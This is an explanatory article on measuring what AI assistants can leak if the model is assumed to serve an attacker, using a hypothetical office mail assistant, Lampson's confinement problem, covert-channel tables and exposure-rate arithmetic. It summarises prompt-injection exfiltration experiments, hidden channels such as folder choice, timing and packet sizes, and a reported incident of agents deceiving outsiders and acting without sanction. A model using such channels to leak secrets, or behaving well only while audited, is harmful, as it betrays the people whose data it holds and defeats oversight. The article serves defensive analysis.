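# Measuring information leakage from AI systems when the model is assumed to be hostile

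## What leakage is and what it means to assume the model is hostile

Information leakage is the escape of confidential information to people who should not have it, through anything they can observe. Computer scientists have studied it since the early 1970s, when they worried about programs on shared computers. It now also arises with language models. An assistant that answers mail, for example, has to read private mail, and what it writes often goes to strangers. How much those strangers could learn depends heavily on what one assumes about the model. The strictest kind of analysis assumes the worst, that the model works for an attacker, and calculates or tests how much information could still get out.

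A hypothetical office assistant has access to a mailbox containing 40 sensitive items, each a unit of information that a given outsider must not learn. Its task does not require it to disclose any of them. One item is a nine-digit identity number, and another is a yes/no medical fact. The assistant writes replies to people outside the office. It also sorts each incoming message into one of four folders, and an outside contractor can see which folder it chooses.

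### What counts as a leak

The language model is only one part of this assistant. The Australian government's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies describe an AI agent as a model together with external tools, data sources, memory and planning workflows. For measuring leakage, it helps to divide the system slightly differently. The model turns text into text. Its context is all the text available to it when it produces an output, including instructions, the incoming message and any mailbox search results. The surrounding software is ordinary code that supplies this context, runs the tools the model calls (to search the mailbox or move a message, for example) and controls which outputs leave the system. An observer is anyone outside the permitted circle who can see some effect of the model's behaviour, whether that is the stranger who reads a reply or the contractor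 who sees only folders. A channel is any effect that can carry information to an observer, including the length of a reply or the time it took.

Researchers define leakage as statistical dependence between the secret and what the observer sees. This includes more than replies that contain the identity number, which is what most people would call a leak. If changing only the secret would leave the probability of every possible output the same, the observer learns nothing. If it would change any of those probabilities, something leaks, whether or not a person reading the output would notice.

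An experiment shows why the wider definition is needed. In *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026) put a four-digit PIN in the instructions of a small open model, told the model to keep it secret, and asked for lists of ten random even numbers. They discarded every list that contained the PIN, a rearrangement of its digits or a number one digit away from it. The remaining lists contained nothing a human reader would object to. An observer with a copy of the model and a good idea of its instructions can try candidate PINs in that copy and pick the one that makes the lists he saw most probable. With about 20 lists per PIN, this method identified 24 of 50 PINs exactly, out of 10,000 possible values, and placed the right PIN among the top five guesses for 36.

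In a control from the same paper, the model was asked for whole numbers from 1 to 10. It gave nearly the same list whatever the PIN was, and the observer did no better than chance. An output that does not vary with the secret cannot leak it. Prose, however, varies a great deal. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), models that held a secret word wrote short stories that never used it, yet a guesser choosing between two candidates picked the right one up to 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When the models were told to avoid the secret's themes, they did so conspicuously, and a guesser who allowed for avoidance could partly exploit this.

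### Bits and entropy

A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values. Someone who knows nothing about it can halve the number of candidates with each well-chosen yes/no question, leaving 5,000 after one answer and 2,500 after two. One bit is the information gained from one such halving. Narrowing 10,000 candidates to one takes log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3, halvings, so a random PIN holds about 13.3 bits. Each further random digit adds about 3.32 bits. The assistant's identity number therefore holds at most 29.9 bits, and the medical fact at most one.

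These figures are upper limits because they assume that all values are equally likely. The general measure is entropy, H = Σ p × log₂(1/p), where p is the probability the observer gives each value before seeing anything and the sum runs over all values. Entropy is highest when the probabilities are equal. If the observer knows that one person in ten has the medical condition, the yes/no fact has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, because guessing "no" would already be right nine times in ten.

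Real PINs also carry less than 13.3 bits. Bonneau, Preibusch and Anderson surveyed more than 1,100 banking customers for *A birthday present every eleven wallets?* and estimated how people choose PINs. According to Help Net Security's *Self-selected PINs aren’t that hard to guess*, 23% of users picked a date, nearly a third of them chose their own birthday, and a thief who knows the birth date and guesses well succeeds about 9% of the time. So any figure in bits depends on an assumption about what the observer already knew. Experimenters usually draw secrets at random to avoid this problem.

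An observation leaks as many bits as it removes from the observer's uncertainty, though researchers measure that reduction in several ways. Narrowing 10,000 equally likely PINs to five leaks about 11 bits and leaves about 2.3 bits of uncertainty. Chatzikokolakis, Alvim and colleagues (2013), in *Measuring Information Leakage using Gain Functions*, point out that a login program leaks something each time it rejects a wrong password, because the rejection eliminates one candidate. For a random four-digit PIN, the first rejection leaks about 0.00014 bits, which is small enough to accept. Researchers measure leakage because a rule that allowed none would forbid most useful programs.

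### The assumption, stated exactly

A fully compromised model is one that the analyst assumes to serve an attacker. In detail:

- The model may produce any output that the surrounding software lets through.
- That output may depend in any way on everything the model has seen, including earlier sessions if the software keeps a memory of them.
- The model may be able to tell a test from real use, and behave differently in each.
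- The observer knows the model's code, that is, the rule by which it turns secrets into outputs.

The model in the office assistant may therefore file a message in the third folder for reasons unrelated to the message. It cannot file anything in a fifth folder, because the software accepts only four.

An outsider could plausibly know the code, as the last item on the list assumes. In the PIN experiment, he had the model itself. The adversary in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) needed less. He sent queries containing made-up secrets to the same commercial model that the victim used, and trained a program to read the traces. Two capable agents may not even need to agree on a code beforehand. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) argues that shared knowledge of the world gives them obvious choices about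 what is worth sending. The assumption is also practical, because a safety figure that relies on the observer's ignorance of the code becomes worthless once he learns it, and nobody inside the office would know that he had.

Calculating leakage requires trusting some parts of the system. Even when the model is assumed to be hostile, the defender still trusts the surrounding software, the hardware and any randomness generated outside the model. The randomness matters when the software adds noise or random delays to obscure what an observer sees, because a model that could predict the noise could cancel it.

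Trusting the surrounding software is also an assumption, and people who defend real systems have recently become more nervous about it. In August 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued interim advice on AI agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the agency warned against relying only on safeguards built into a model, which is consistent with assuming the model is hostile. The agency also warned that agents may discover weaknesses in the technical controls around them. The hostile-model assumption covers a model that abuses every freedom the software gives it, but not one that breaks the software, so a bound calculated for the intact software no longer applies after such a break.

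### Three ways a model could come to serve an attacker

The most common route is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content the model reads. Any stranger can try this on the office assistant by sending it an email. The joint guidance from ASD's ACSC and its partners gives the example of a phishing message that causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware.

Someone may also have tampered with the model before the office installed it. The agencies mention corrupted training data, model manipulation and attacks on the supply chain. A model with altered weights could behave normally until it received an input that the attacker had trained it to react to.

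The model may also act on aims that nobody gave it. Until recently this concern was mostly theoretical. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking exercise 122 times in July 2026, and its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 10 runs in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the open internet. In the worst case, an agent invented several online identities to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code. AISI had switched on internet access and switched off the developers' filters, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task appear to have no legitimate solution. These runs are evidence that a model can deceive outsiders when no attacker is involved, but not that models aim to leak secrets, since the agents were not smuggling out confidential data.

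One assumption can cover all of these cases because each gives the model some rule f, possibly with some randomness, that takes what the model has seen and returns an output the software accepts. An injected email produces one such f, because the email is part of what the model has seen and obeying it is one way for the output to depend on that. Tampered weights produce another f, and unintended goals another. If a limit on leakage holds for every f, it holds for whichever one the office actually has, so the analyst doesn't need to know which one that is or how likely each is.

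The assumption that the model is hostile is a little too broad in some cases. A model that drifts into odd behaviour on its own may have no outside confederate who can read its outputs, but we assume one anyway. The resulting limit is still valid for the third route, but looser than necessary.

### From Lampson's bill to the 2026 guidance

The idea dates from 1973, when Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* described a customer who runs a program, called the service, that belongs to someone else. The customer must give the service confidential data to process. The service's owner must receive a bill but not the data. The problem is how the customer can be sure that the service passes none of the data on.

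Lampson set out to confine "an arbitrary program", which is a worst-case assumption because it relies on nothing about the service's intentions or record. He also noticed that a leak usually leaves no sign, whereas a faulty computation leaves the customer with a wrong answer. This makes leakage harder to deal with than bad work.

The bill is a legitimate output that has to be sent, but the service can make the amount depend on the customer's data. Lampson estimated that a suitably restricted format would reduce what a bill can carry to "a few bits or tens of bits", and that eliminating the leak would take more drastic measures. Total isolation, where the service calls no other program, would be sufficient, but he judged it "quite impractical". A better rule lets the customer determine the bill from published prices and lets the service's owner refuse the job. For channels not intended to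 carry information, such as the load a program puts on the machine, he thought full enforcement might take too many resources. He suggested limiting the capacity of these channels as a less demanding alternative for customers who can accept some leakage.

Nearly every part of the office assistant example has a counterpart in Lampson's setup. The model corresponds to the service, and the contractor to the service's owner. The choice of folder corresponds to the bill, since it is a legitimate output in a restricted format that the model can make depend on anything in the mailbox. With four folders, it carries at most 2 bits per message. The trusted software around the model corresponds to Lampson's supervisor, which the customer has to trust not to leak. Lampson warned that a trustworthy supervisor is hard to write.

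Language models changed the reason for distrust. Lampson's customer distrusted a stranger's program, but the office may have grounds to treat even a carefully chosen model as hostile, because outsiders can send it text. David C, technical director for platforms research at the NCSC, made this argument in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. Engineers can stop SQL injection, the older attack on databases, by separating commands from data. A language model has no such separation and only predicts what comes next in a run of text. David C therefore calls models "inherently confusable" and doubts that anyone will ever fully fix the problem. The article's advice is close to Lampson's. Designers should assume that an injection can do whatever harm an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools, and should constrain the system with ordinary deterministic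 code outside the model.

Official guidance then took up part of this. On 1 May 2026, six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services* (CISA, 2026). It advises organisations to "assume that agentic AI systems may behave unexpectedly" and to use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. This assumption is much milder than hostility, and the document contains no calculation of what could leak. The restriction to non-sensitive tasks is severe, however. Taken literally, it rules out the office assistant, with its 40 sensitive items. By August, official warnings were stronger. UK Defence Journal's *UK cyber agency warns over frontier AI behaviour* quotes the NCSC's chief technology officer on "unsanctioned actions" and "human-like deceptive behaviour" by models on the open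 internet.

### Three questions that people run together

"Does the assistant leak?" can mean at least three things.

Measuring leakage can mean measuring how often a model leaks in ordinary use, when nobody is trying to make it leak. The PIN lists and the short stories belong here, since the requests were innocent and the models were not hostile, as far as anyone knows. So does most of the work by Fairoze and colleagues, who tested eight commercial models in April 2026. From answers to everyday requests, they recovered two-digit secrets perfectly from two of the models and four-digit secrets in 82% of cases from Claude Opus 4.6. They also inferred facts about users, such as health conditions, from that model's routine writing. Their trained reader's rate of correct detections exceeded its rate of false alarms by 0.319, compared with 0.058 for a general-purpose judge that only looked for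 disclosure in the text.

Measuring leakage can mean measuring how often an outsider can make the model leak. Fairoze and colleagues let an adversary inject instructions into a realistic personal agent that held a nine-digit US Social Security number. Their figures imply that the adversary recovered the whole number in about 74% of trials with Claude Opus 4.6 and 41% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Asking for the number directly never worked with either model.

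Measuring leakage can also mean asking how much any model could leak if it were put in this one's place. The reason to assume a fully compromised model is to ask this question. The answer comes from the system's design, specifically what enters the context and what the software lets out, so no experiment on a particular model can settle it.

For the same secret, channels and amount of traffic, the answer either stays the same or rises from ordinary use to a determined outsider to any model at all. People go wrong when they use the answer to one question to settle another. Two of the eight commercial models, GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast, never leaked secrets of four digits or more at better than chance. That is a good result for ordinary use, but using either model in the office assistant would not change the third answer, because the folders and replies would be the same. Instructions have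 the same limitation. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that warning the model of a leakage audit cut the observer's success at telling five conditions apart from 79.2% to 44.0%, where chance is 20%. A hostile model would ignore the warning or behave until the audit was over, so a clean test record also cannot rule out that a model is hostile.

### The case against assuming the worst

The main objection to the assumption is that every useful system fails under it. The office assistant writes free text to strangers, and a single ordinary reply has room for the identity number many times over, so the verdict is that the assistant could leak all of it. Every other program that reads private mail and writes to outsiders gets the same verdict, however careful its model is. The verdict therefore doesn't help an office manager choose between two such products, because she needs to know which is more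 likely to cause trouble.

This description of the assumption's limits is fair. Assuming the model is hostile doesn't tell us how likely it is to be hostile, so "could leak 30 bits" is not a forecast. The first two questions are the right ones for choosing between models.

Assuming the model is hostile shows what a design guarantees without relying on the model's good behaviour, and designs differ in this. If the software never lets the identity number into the context, nor anything that depends on it, then no model can send it, however hostile. An assistant that only sorts mail into four folders can leak only a small, known amount per message, while one that writes letters can leak a very large amount. These differences remain when the model changes, which matters when suppliers replace their models every few months. After its own incident, AISI similarly concluded that containment should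 not depend on the model's decision to leave its boundaries alone. David C concludes that where the worst case is unacceptable and no redesign will reduce it, the job may not suit a language model. That seems right for some jobs, but most offices will probably accept the risk for a mail assistant, and the calculation at least shows them what they are relying on the model for.

Schroeder de Witt worries instead that a small figure may reassure people too much. He accepts the classical bound that an observer can learn at most the channel's capacity times the number of messages, whatever the sender does. But a sender that understands the data will use those few bits to reveal the most damaging item. The folder channel carries 2 bits per message, which is a small fraction of the 29.9 bits in the identity number but twice what is needed to reveal the medical fact.

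## Listing the secrets, the observers and the channels

Judging a channel requires knowing what could leak and who is watching, so the practical work starts with listing the secrets, the observers and the channels. Making these lists takes almost no mathematics, but mistakes are serious because leakage through an omitted channel can push the total above the calculated upper bound.

### The mailbox and its 40 items

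When an email reaches the office assistant, the surrounding software puts it into the model's context along with some standing instructions. The model can reply to the sender, file the message, search the mailbox, and save a short note that the software will show it in later sessions. The contractor, who looks after the filing system, sees a list of message numbers and the folder each one went to, but he can't open the messages.

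Two of the 40 sensitive items, the identity number and the medical fact, concern the same employee. The other 38 are typical of an office, such as salaries, passwords and the price in an unsent bid.

For each item, the analyst writes down its possible values, how well an observer could guess it beforehand, and who must not learn it. The identity number has a billion possible values, which is 29.9 bits to a stranger. If the contractor once saw a payslip showing the last four digits, only 100,000 values remain for him, or 16.6 bits. Because predictability depends on the observer as well as the item, a careful list gives the worst case among the possible observers.

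The entry should describe the fact, not just the words that state it in the mailbox. A reply that mentions the employee's regular clinic visits could disclose the medical condition without naming it. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested where AI agents put private data during simulated office work. Of the leaks it classified, 82% were rewordings that a search for known strings or number formats would miss.

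Deciding who may not learn an item takes judgement. El Yagoubi and colleagues had two specialists rate whether each task required each of its fields of private data, and permitted a field only if both thought it at least probably necessary. The median task had 29 private fields, of which 3 were permitted. Permission could also depend on the channel, so an agent might be allowed to tell another agent a patient's name but not to write it to a log. In the mailbox example, no outsider may learn any of the 40 items through any channel. This rule is stricter than those in most real offices, and it makes the calculations easier.

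### Who can see what

The office knows about two observers, the recipients and the contractor, because it put them there. Recipients see the text of a reply, its length, and whether and when it arrives. The contractor sees the folders, and the order and time in which messages arrive in them.

Other observers come with the installation. An outside firm may maintain the surrounding software and read its logs when something breaks. Those logs typically record every tool call, including the search terms, and sometimes the model's written reasoning. If the model runs on a supplier's computers, anyone on the network in between can watch the encrypted traffic, which hides the words but not the size and timing of each piece. Some messages to the office may also come from software agents, such as a travel company's booking agent. An agent receives no more in a single reply than a person would, but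 it can exchange hundreds of messages in an afternoon.

Observers can also talk to each other, or turn out to be the same person. If the contractor writes to the office from a private address, he sees both the folders and the replies. The analyst should treat two observers as one observer with both views unless there is a good reason to think they are separate.

### The kinds of channel

The text of a reply is the obvious channel and can usually carry the most information. Tool arguments, the words or values the model supplies when it calls a tool, are easier to forget. When the model searches the office's own mailbox, for example, the firm that reads the logs can see the search terms.

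The four folders show that the choice of action is a channel, and the order of actions is one too. The UC Davis course *ECS 235B, Foundations of Computer and Information Security* (2026) defines a timing channel by the "temporal or ordering relationship" among uses of a shared resource, and gives the order of reads on a disk as an example. The order in which the assistant files the morning's mail therefore belongs on the list of channels, even if every message ends up in the right folder.

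Stored memory can leak information after a delay. No outsider reads the assistant's notes, but next week's reply can depend on them. If an office clears the context after each message but keeps the notes, information can still pass from one session to the next.

A reply's length and timing can carry information regardless of its wording. A refusal or silence can too, since the recipient notices when no answer comes. This is true even when a filter in the surrounding software blocked the reply, because the model could influence whether the filter triggered.

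### How analysts searched operating systems

Lampson's examples of leaking programs prompted two decades of work on finding leakage channels in shared computers. In *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (1983), Kemmerer complained that most searches were still ad hoc and proposed using a table. Each row is an attribute of a resource that two programs share, such as whether a file is locked. Each column is an operation that a program can request, such as locking a file or checking whether it is locked. The analyst writes R in a cell if the operation reads the attribute and M if it modifies it.

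A row becomes a candidate if the sender can cause an M and the receiver can cause an R. File locks qualify because one program can change a lock and another can check it, even though locks are meant to stop two programs from writing to a file at once, not to store data. Kemmerer also requires some way to start the two programs and keep them synchronized. Working out whether one exists takes, in his words, "imagination and insight into the system".

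Some operations read an attribute indirectly. In Kemmerer's illustration, a login operation reads the password file and updates a record of who is active. A second operation reads only that record, but its output may still depend on the passwords. The analyst therefore adds an R for the password file to the second operation's column, and repeats this process until there are no new marks to add.

The table is less suited to timing channels. Kemmerer gives conditions for them too (the receiver needs a clock, and the sender needs a way to slow the receiver down), but UT Austin's lecture slides *Detecting Covert Channels* state that the method does not work for them. Any shared processor adds a row for response time, and that row shows little about where the delays come from.

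The table also depends on the description of the system used to build it. *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993) compares two tables for the same three variables in the Xenix operating system, one drawn from the reference manuals and the other from an automated analysis of source code. The table drawn from the manuals missed about half of the relevant operations for one variable and a third for another. Automated tools had the opposite fault of reporting too much. One reported 117 illegal flows in a program of about twenty lines, and 116 were false alarms.

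Once analysts had found a channel, they estimated its rate in bits per second. They could compare it with the figures in *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, a section of the criteria for evaluating secure computers that the US Department of Defense first published in 1983. The guideline classes rates above 100 bits per second as high, because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed. It accepts channels below 1 bit per second in most settings. Under the guideline, systems should also, where possible, be able to record the use of any channel that might exceed 0.1 bits per second.

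Gligor doubted that any fixed figure could be right. A 64-bit encryption key that stays in use for eight hours would leak through a channel of 0.1 bits per second in under 11 minutes. But a channel of 10,000 bits per second might be tolerable for a store of 10,000 satellite images, since it would leak less than 0.2% of them in an hour. At 0.1 bits per second, the office's identity number would take about five minutes to leak, and the medical fact ten seconds.

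### What carries over to a language model

The same table works for an AI model with few changes. Each row is now something the model can vary, and the analyst asks who can see it. Indirect reads matter as much as before, but the assistant's stored notes take the place of the record of active users.

An analyst can drop Kemmerer's condition that the sender and receiver need a way to start communicating and stay synchronized. A fully compromised model is assumed to cooperate with the observer, so anything that the model can change and an outsider can notice counts as a channel. This makes the list longer, but compiling it takes less guesswork about how an attacker would proceed.

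Kemmerer left out legitimate channels because ordinary access rules were supposed to deal with them, and Gligor's version of the method has the analyst mark authorised channels as of no consequence. This table has to include channels even if the office approved them, because the authorised reply is the office's widest channel and goes to exactly the people who must not learn the 40 items.

Bits per second are also a poor unit for an assistant that acts only when mail arrives. Suppose it files 200 messages a day. At 2 bits each, the folders carry up to 400 bits a day, or about 0.005 bits per second. That is a twentieth of the rate at which the old guideline recommends keeping a record, yet it is enough to leak the identity number thirteen times a day. Multiplying bits per message by the number of messages gives a more accurate measure, particularly since anyone who can send the office mail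 can increase that number.

### What a short list misses

Most tests of AI systems inspect the final answer, but *AgentLeak* shows that there can be much more to inspect. El Yagoubi and colleagues wrote 1,000 tasks, split evenly between healthcare, finance, law and corporate work, and half of the tasks involved no attacker. They gave the tasks to five models that were already about a year old, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model did each task once alone and once as a pair of agents, with a coordinator handing work to a second agent. This produced 4,979 usable records.

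The benchmark lists seven channels: final outputs, messages between agents, tool inputs, tool outputs, shared memory, logs, and stored files. The main experiment measured three of them. When the agents worked in pairs, at least one forbidden field appeared in the final output in 27.2% of records, in the messages between agents in 68.8%, and in shared memory in 46.7%. At least one of the three contained such a field in 68.9% of records.

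In 41.7% of all records, the final output was clean but a message or the memory contained a violation. El Yagoubi and colleagues present this figure as the share of violations that an output-only audit would miss, but it is a share of all records. Such an audit would miss about 60% of the records with a violation anywhere, so they understate their result.

The short list also changes which model looks better. GPT-4o leaked less than Llama 3.3 70B in final outputs (17.2% against 26.9%) but more in messages between agents (76.8% against 67.8%). In a smaller sample of 100 tasks per model, the agents passed sensitive data to external tools in 62% to 86% of tasks, depending on the model, and the rates for logs were generally higher.

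However, most of this was not leakage in the sense used here. The two agents belonged to the same system, and a message between them reaches an observer only if someone who isn't permitted to see the data can read it. El Yagoubi and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their benchmark as mainly a measure of unnecessary sharing. The 68.8% shows that sensitive data often ends up in places an output audit doesn't cover, but it doesn't estimate what outsiders learned. Whether the data leaks from those places depends on who is on the list of observers.

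*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which data reached an outsider. An agent had sensitive data in its context and a tool for making web requests. A user asked it to summarise a web page in which an attacker had planted instructions. In 423 of 480 runs, the agent sent a request to the attacker's server. The summary it gave the user looked harmless in 95% of those cases, so someone who read only the summaries would have caught about 21 of the 423. In 120 control runs with ordinary pages, the agent never contacted that server.

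The 88% success rate comes from one small model, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters, in a set-up that deliberately favoured the attacker, so it is weak evidence about other agents. The need to check web requests as well as answers is more general, because any agent that can make such requests can leak secrets through them even when its answers reveal nothing. Where the defender intervenes also matters. In a follow-up test, two thirds of the attacks still succeeded after Lan and colleagues added a warning to the agent's instructions, but none succeeded when the software refused requests to any address outside an approved list.

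Both experiments looked for sensitive data in something the agent wrote. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) did not need to read any text. Chat services usually send an answer in small pieces as the model produces it, and encryption barely changes the size of each piece. McDonald and Bar Or asked 28 commercial models about the legality of money laundering in 100 different phrasings, mixed these queries with more than 11,000 unrelated questions, and trained classifiers to recognise the topic from packet sizes and timings alone.

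McDonald and Bar Or project that, for 17 of the 28 models, an eavesdropper looking for a topic that comes up in only one of every 10,000 conversations could find 5% to 20% of those conversations with no false alarms. They extrapolated from test data, and real traffic would be messier. But the models in the test were not trying to signal anything, and a hostile model that controls the length of its answers could presumably leak more.

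Microsoft's blog post about the work, *Whisper Leak* (2025), gives an internet provider or someone on the same Wi-Fi as examples of such an eavesdropper. It also reports that OpenAI, Mistral, Microsoft and xAI had introduced protections by November 2025. Microsoft's adds text of random length to each piece of the response, and the company no longer considers the attack a practical risk. In the researchers' own test, this padding reduced the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9% (100% is perfect), a modest improvement to rely on if the model is hostile.

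Some channels come from the machinery that runs the model, and the office may never hear of them. Many suppliers speed models up by guessing several words ahead and keeping the correct guesses, which makes the rhythm of the output depend on its content. Research collected in Schneier's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* shows that an eavesdropper can use this rhythm to tell which of 50 known prompts a user sent, with over 75% accuracy in one setting. McDonald and Bar Or mention that answers also come faster if the supplier has recently processed a similar prompt. Another customer on the same machine can observe this, and few offices would think to list that customer as an observer.

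### The mailbox list, and how to test it

The table puts the office's channels in Kemmerer's form. The model can change everything in the first column, so only the observers need marks.

| What the model can vary | Recipient (human or agent) | Contractor | Log reader | Network eavesdropper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words of a reply | Yes | No | If the log keeps replies | No |
| Length of a reply | Yes | No | Yes | Roughly |
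| Whether a reply comes at all | Yes | No | Yes | Probably |
| Folder chosen | No | Yes | Yes | Perhaps, if folder names differ in length |
| Order of actions | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Time taken | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Search terms and other tool arguments | No | No | Yes | Length only |
| Stored notes | Later, through replies | Later, through folders | Yes | Length only |

The office first considered two observers and two channels, but the table has far more combinations. Some are easy to remove. If the folders are named 1, 2, 3 and 4, the length of the name no longer reveals the choice. If the supplier sends each reply in one piece, the eavesdropper gets a single size and time instead of a long sequence.

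To test whether the list is complete, the analyst asks what each observer could notice that isn't in the table. Gligor describes a strict version of this question, called noninterference. One program does not interfere with another if the second would receive the same outputs had the first done nothing. To apply this to the assistant, an engineer can replace the model with a simple program that varies one thing at a time, while a colleague records everything that reaches the recipient, the contractor, the log and the network. If a recorded difference has no row in the table, a channel is missing. The substitute program is necessary because a hostile model could behave well throughout the test.

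Finding no difference doesn't prove the list complete, because the engineer varies only what she has thought of and her colleague records only where he has thought to look. Kemmerer claimed only that his method increases confidence. In this office, they might well overlook the supplier's invoice as a channel. Suppliers commonly charge by the amount of text, so an outside bookkeeper who opens the monthly bill learns roughly how much the assistant wrote, which the model controls.

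## Choosing what an exposure rate counts

Once it has the lists, the office can run the assistant on ordinary mail, log what the model reads and what outsiders receive, and count the sensitive items in each. People usually report such a count as a percentage, called an exposure rate or leakage rate. The percentage has no meaning unless they also state the event counted, the denominator, the observer and the test conditions.

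Suppose the log covers 100 runs, each handling one incoming message with no attacker involved. In every run the model reads 25 of the 40 sensitive items. A judge (a person or another model) then reads the replies and flags 8 escaped items, all in the same 6 runs.

### Four percentages from one log

| Calculation | Result | Decision it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| 25 items read ÷ 40 items in the mailbox | 62.5% | How much of the mailbox the software should let the model read |
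| 6 runs with an escape ÷ 100 runs | 6% | Whether someone should check replies before they leave |
| 8 escaped items ÷ 2,500 items read (25 in each of 100 runs) | 0.32% | Which of two models is more discreet with what it reads |
| 8 escaped items ÷ 4,000 items in reach (40 in each of 100 runs) | 0.2% | What to tell employees about the risk to their data |

The 62.5% is a context exposure rate, the share of sensitive items that enter the model's context. The other three are output exposure rates, the share of items, runs or attempts in which a sensitive item is visible to an observer. All four figures are correct, but a supplier would presumably advertise the 0.2% and a rival would quote the 6%, which is thirty times as large.

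At 200 messages a day, 6% means about 12 replies a day that disclose something. A manager can use that to decide whether to pay someone to read the replies before they go out. The 0.2% wouldn't help her decide, because the 8 items could have leaked in 8 different runs or all in one.

The 0.32% rate can be used to compare models that read different amounts, but it also falls when a model reads more items and leaks the same number. If a new version reads all 40 items in every run and the same 8 escape, the rate falls to 0.2%, although outsiders have learned just as much. The office should therefore quote this rate next to the context exposure rate. Multiplying the two (0.32% × 62.5%) gives the 0.2% in the last row.

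That last figure is the average chance that a given item leaks in a given run, but the rates for individual items can differ widely. If the identity number leaked in all 6 runs, its own rate would be 6%, while the other 39 items would average about 0.05%.

Real agents leak some kinds of item far more often than others. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 agents 936 office tasks containing 2,771 facts that particular recipients must not learn. On average, the agents leaked 84.7% of the personal preferences, 29.4% of the Social Security numbers and 17.1% of the credit card details. The most careful agent, Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code, leaked at least one protected fact in 32.5% of tasks on a single run, and in 46.0% of tasks on at least one of five runs. The study kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked, so these figures are stress-test results,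 not estimates for ordinary office work.

The right denominator depends on the fault being measured. *ToolPrivacyBench* (2026) includes a rate per tool call to distinguish agents that leak several fields in one call from those that leak a little in many calls. A denominator can also change between tests. *CanaryBench* (2026) plants marked strings in conversations and checks whether they reappear in published summaries of groups of conversations. In one run, strings from 51 of 1,835 conversations (2.8%) reappeared. The 1,835 includes only conversations in published groups, so a stricter rule for publishing changes the denominator as well as the number of leaks.

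### What a hostile model has read

For a fully compromised model, the context exposure rate matters most. A hostile model can avoid leaking during a test or send data in a form the judge doesn't recognise, but it cannot send an item if nothing it has read depends on that item. The analyst therefore assumes the model could send every item it has read.

Engineers in information-flow control, which attaches labels to data and tracks them through a system, have arrived at the same rule. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats the model as an untrusted component and concludes that, when the model's input mixes several sources, the only safe assumption for now is that the output carries the labels of all of them. If the office assistant read 25 sensitive items and then replied only "Thank you", the reply would carry 25 labels.

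Under this rule, every piece of data soon carries every label, and the labels stop being useful. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) calls the rule sound but possibly too conservative, and describes a way to loosen it. The software works out which messages influenced a reply and has the model rewrite the reply from those messages alone. This reduces what the final reply can carry, provided the choice of messages doesn't depend on the rest of the mailbox.

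Labels also have to persist after the session ends. When a command creates or changes a file, *Flowsh* (2026), a command shell for AI agents, gives the file the labels of everything that may have influenced it, and applies those labels again when a later command reads the file. The assistant's stored notes need to be labeled the same way. If each run read a random 25 of the 40 items and the notes preserved them, the rate per run would stay at 62.5%, but two runs would together cover about 86% of the mailbox on average, and five runs over 99%.

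A more serious problem is that 62.5% counts only what the model chose to read. *GapLeak* (2026) distinguishes the sources an agent is authorised to use from those it can reach. In its tests, a website had a field that no authorised source could fill. A person would leave the field blank, but the agents often fetched the answer from a source they were not supposed to use, and unauthorised disclosure averaged about 37%. The office assistant can search the whole mailbox, so a hostile model in its place could read all 40 items. Unless the surrounding software refuses some searches, the worst-case context exposure rate is 100%.

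Tools and users cause much of the model's unnecessary reading. *AgentSCOPE* (Ngong, Murugesan and colleagues, 2026) followed personal data through 62 scenarios in which an assistant used someone's email, calendar and files. Depending on the model, the final output disclosed something inappropriate in 24% to 40% of scenarios, while an inappropriate flow of data occurred at some stage in about 82% to 94%. Many of these flows arose because an email or calendar tool returned more than the task needed, and others because the user's request contained too much information. Ordinary code can limit what a tool returns, and the limit holds even if the model is hostile.

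### Disclosures that the task requires

Some disclosures are the purpose of the task. The usual way to separate them from leaks is contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, which holds that a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of its setting. *Loose Lips* (2026) gives the example of a patient who may reasonably share medical data with a physician but would not expect a bank's loan officer to see it.

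Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, list five things needed to describe an information flow: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the conditions under which it passes. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) points out that changing any one of them could change what people expect. Whether a flow is permitted therefore depends on more than the item of information itself.

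The office permits no disclosure of its 40 items, so it subtracts nothing from the denominator of 4,000 (40 items in each of 100 runs). Suppose it allowed disclosure of the identity number to a pension provider that needs it, and 10 of the 100 runs were replies to that provider. The office would then subtract those 10 cases, leaving 3,990, and would not count the number's appearance in those replies as an escape. If the contractor learned the number from the folders during the same runs, that would still count as a leak to him.

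Someone has to decide what a task requires, preferably before seeing what the model did. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han et al., 2026) counts an item as necessary only if the task would fail without it, which excludes items that are merely useful for confirmation or background. It fixes these decisions before running any model, which removes the temptation to call a disclosure necessary after it has happened.

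Guo and colleagues had a language model judge each fact from three points of view, ranging from very strict about privacy to unconcerned, and kept a fact as protected only if all three agreed. A human reviewer checked a sample of 157 protected facts and agreed with the label for 94.3% of them. The disagreements were reasonable, for example over whether hotel staff should learn a guest's preferences to offer better service.

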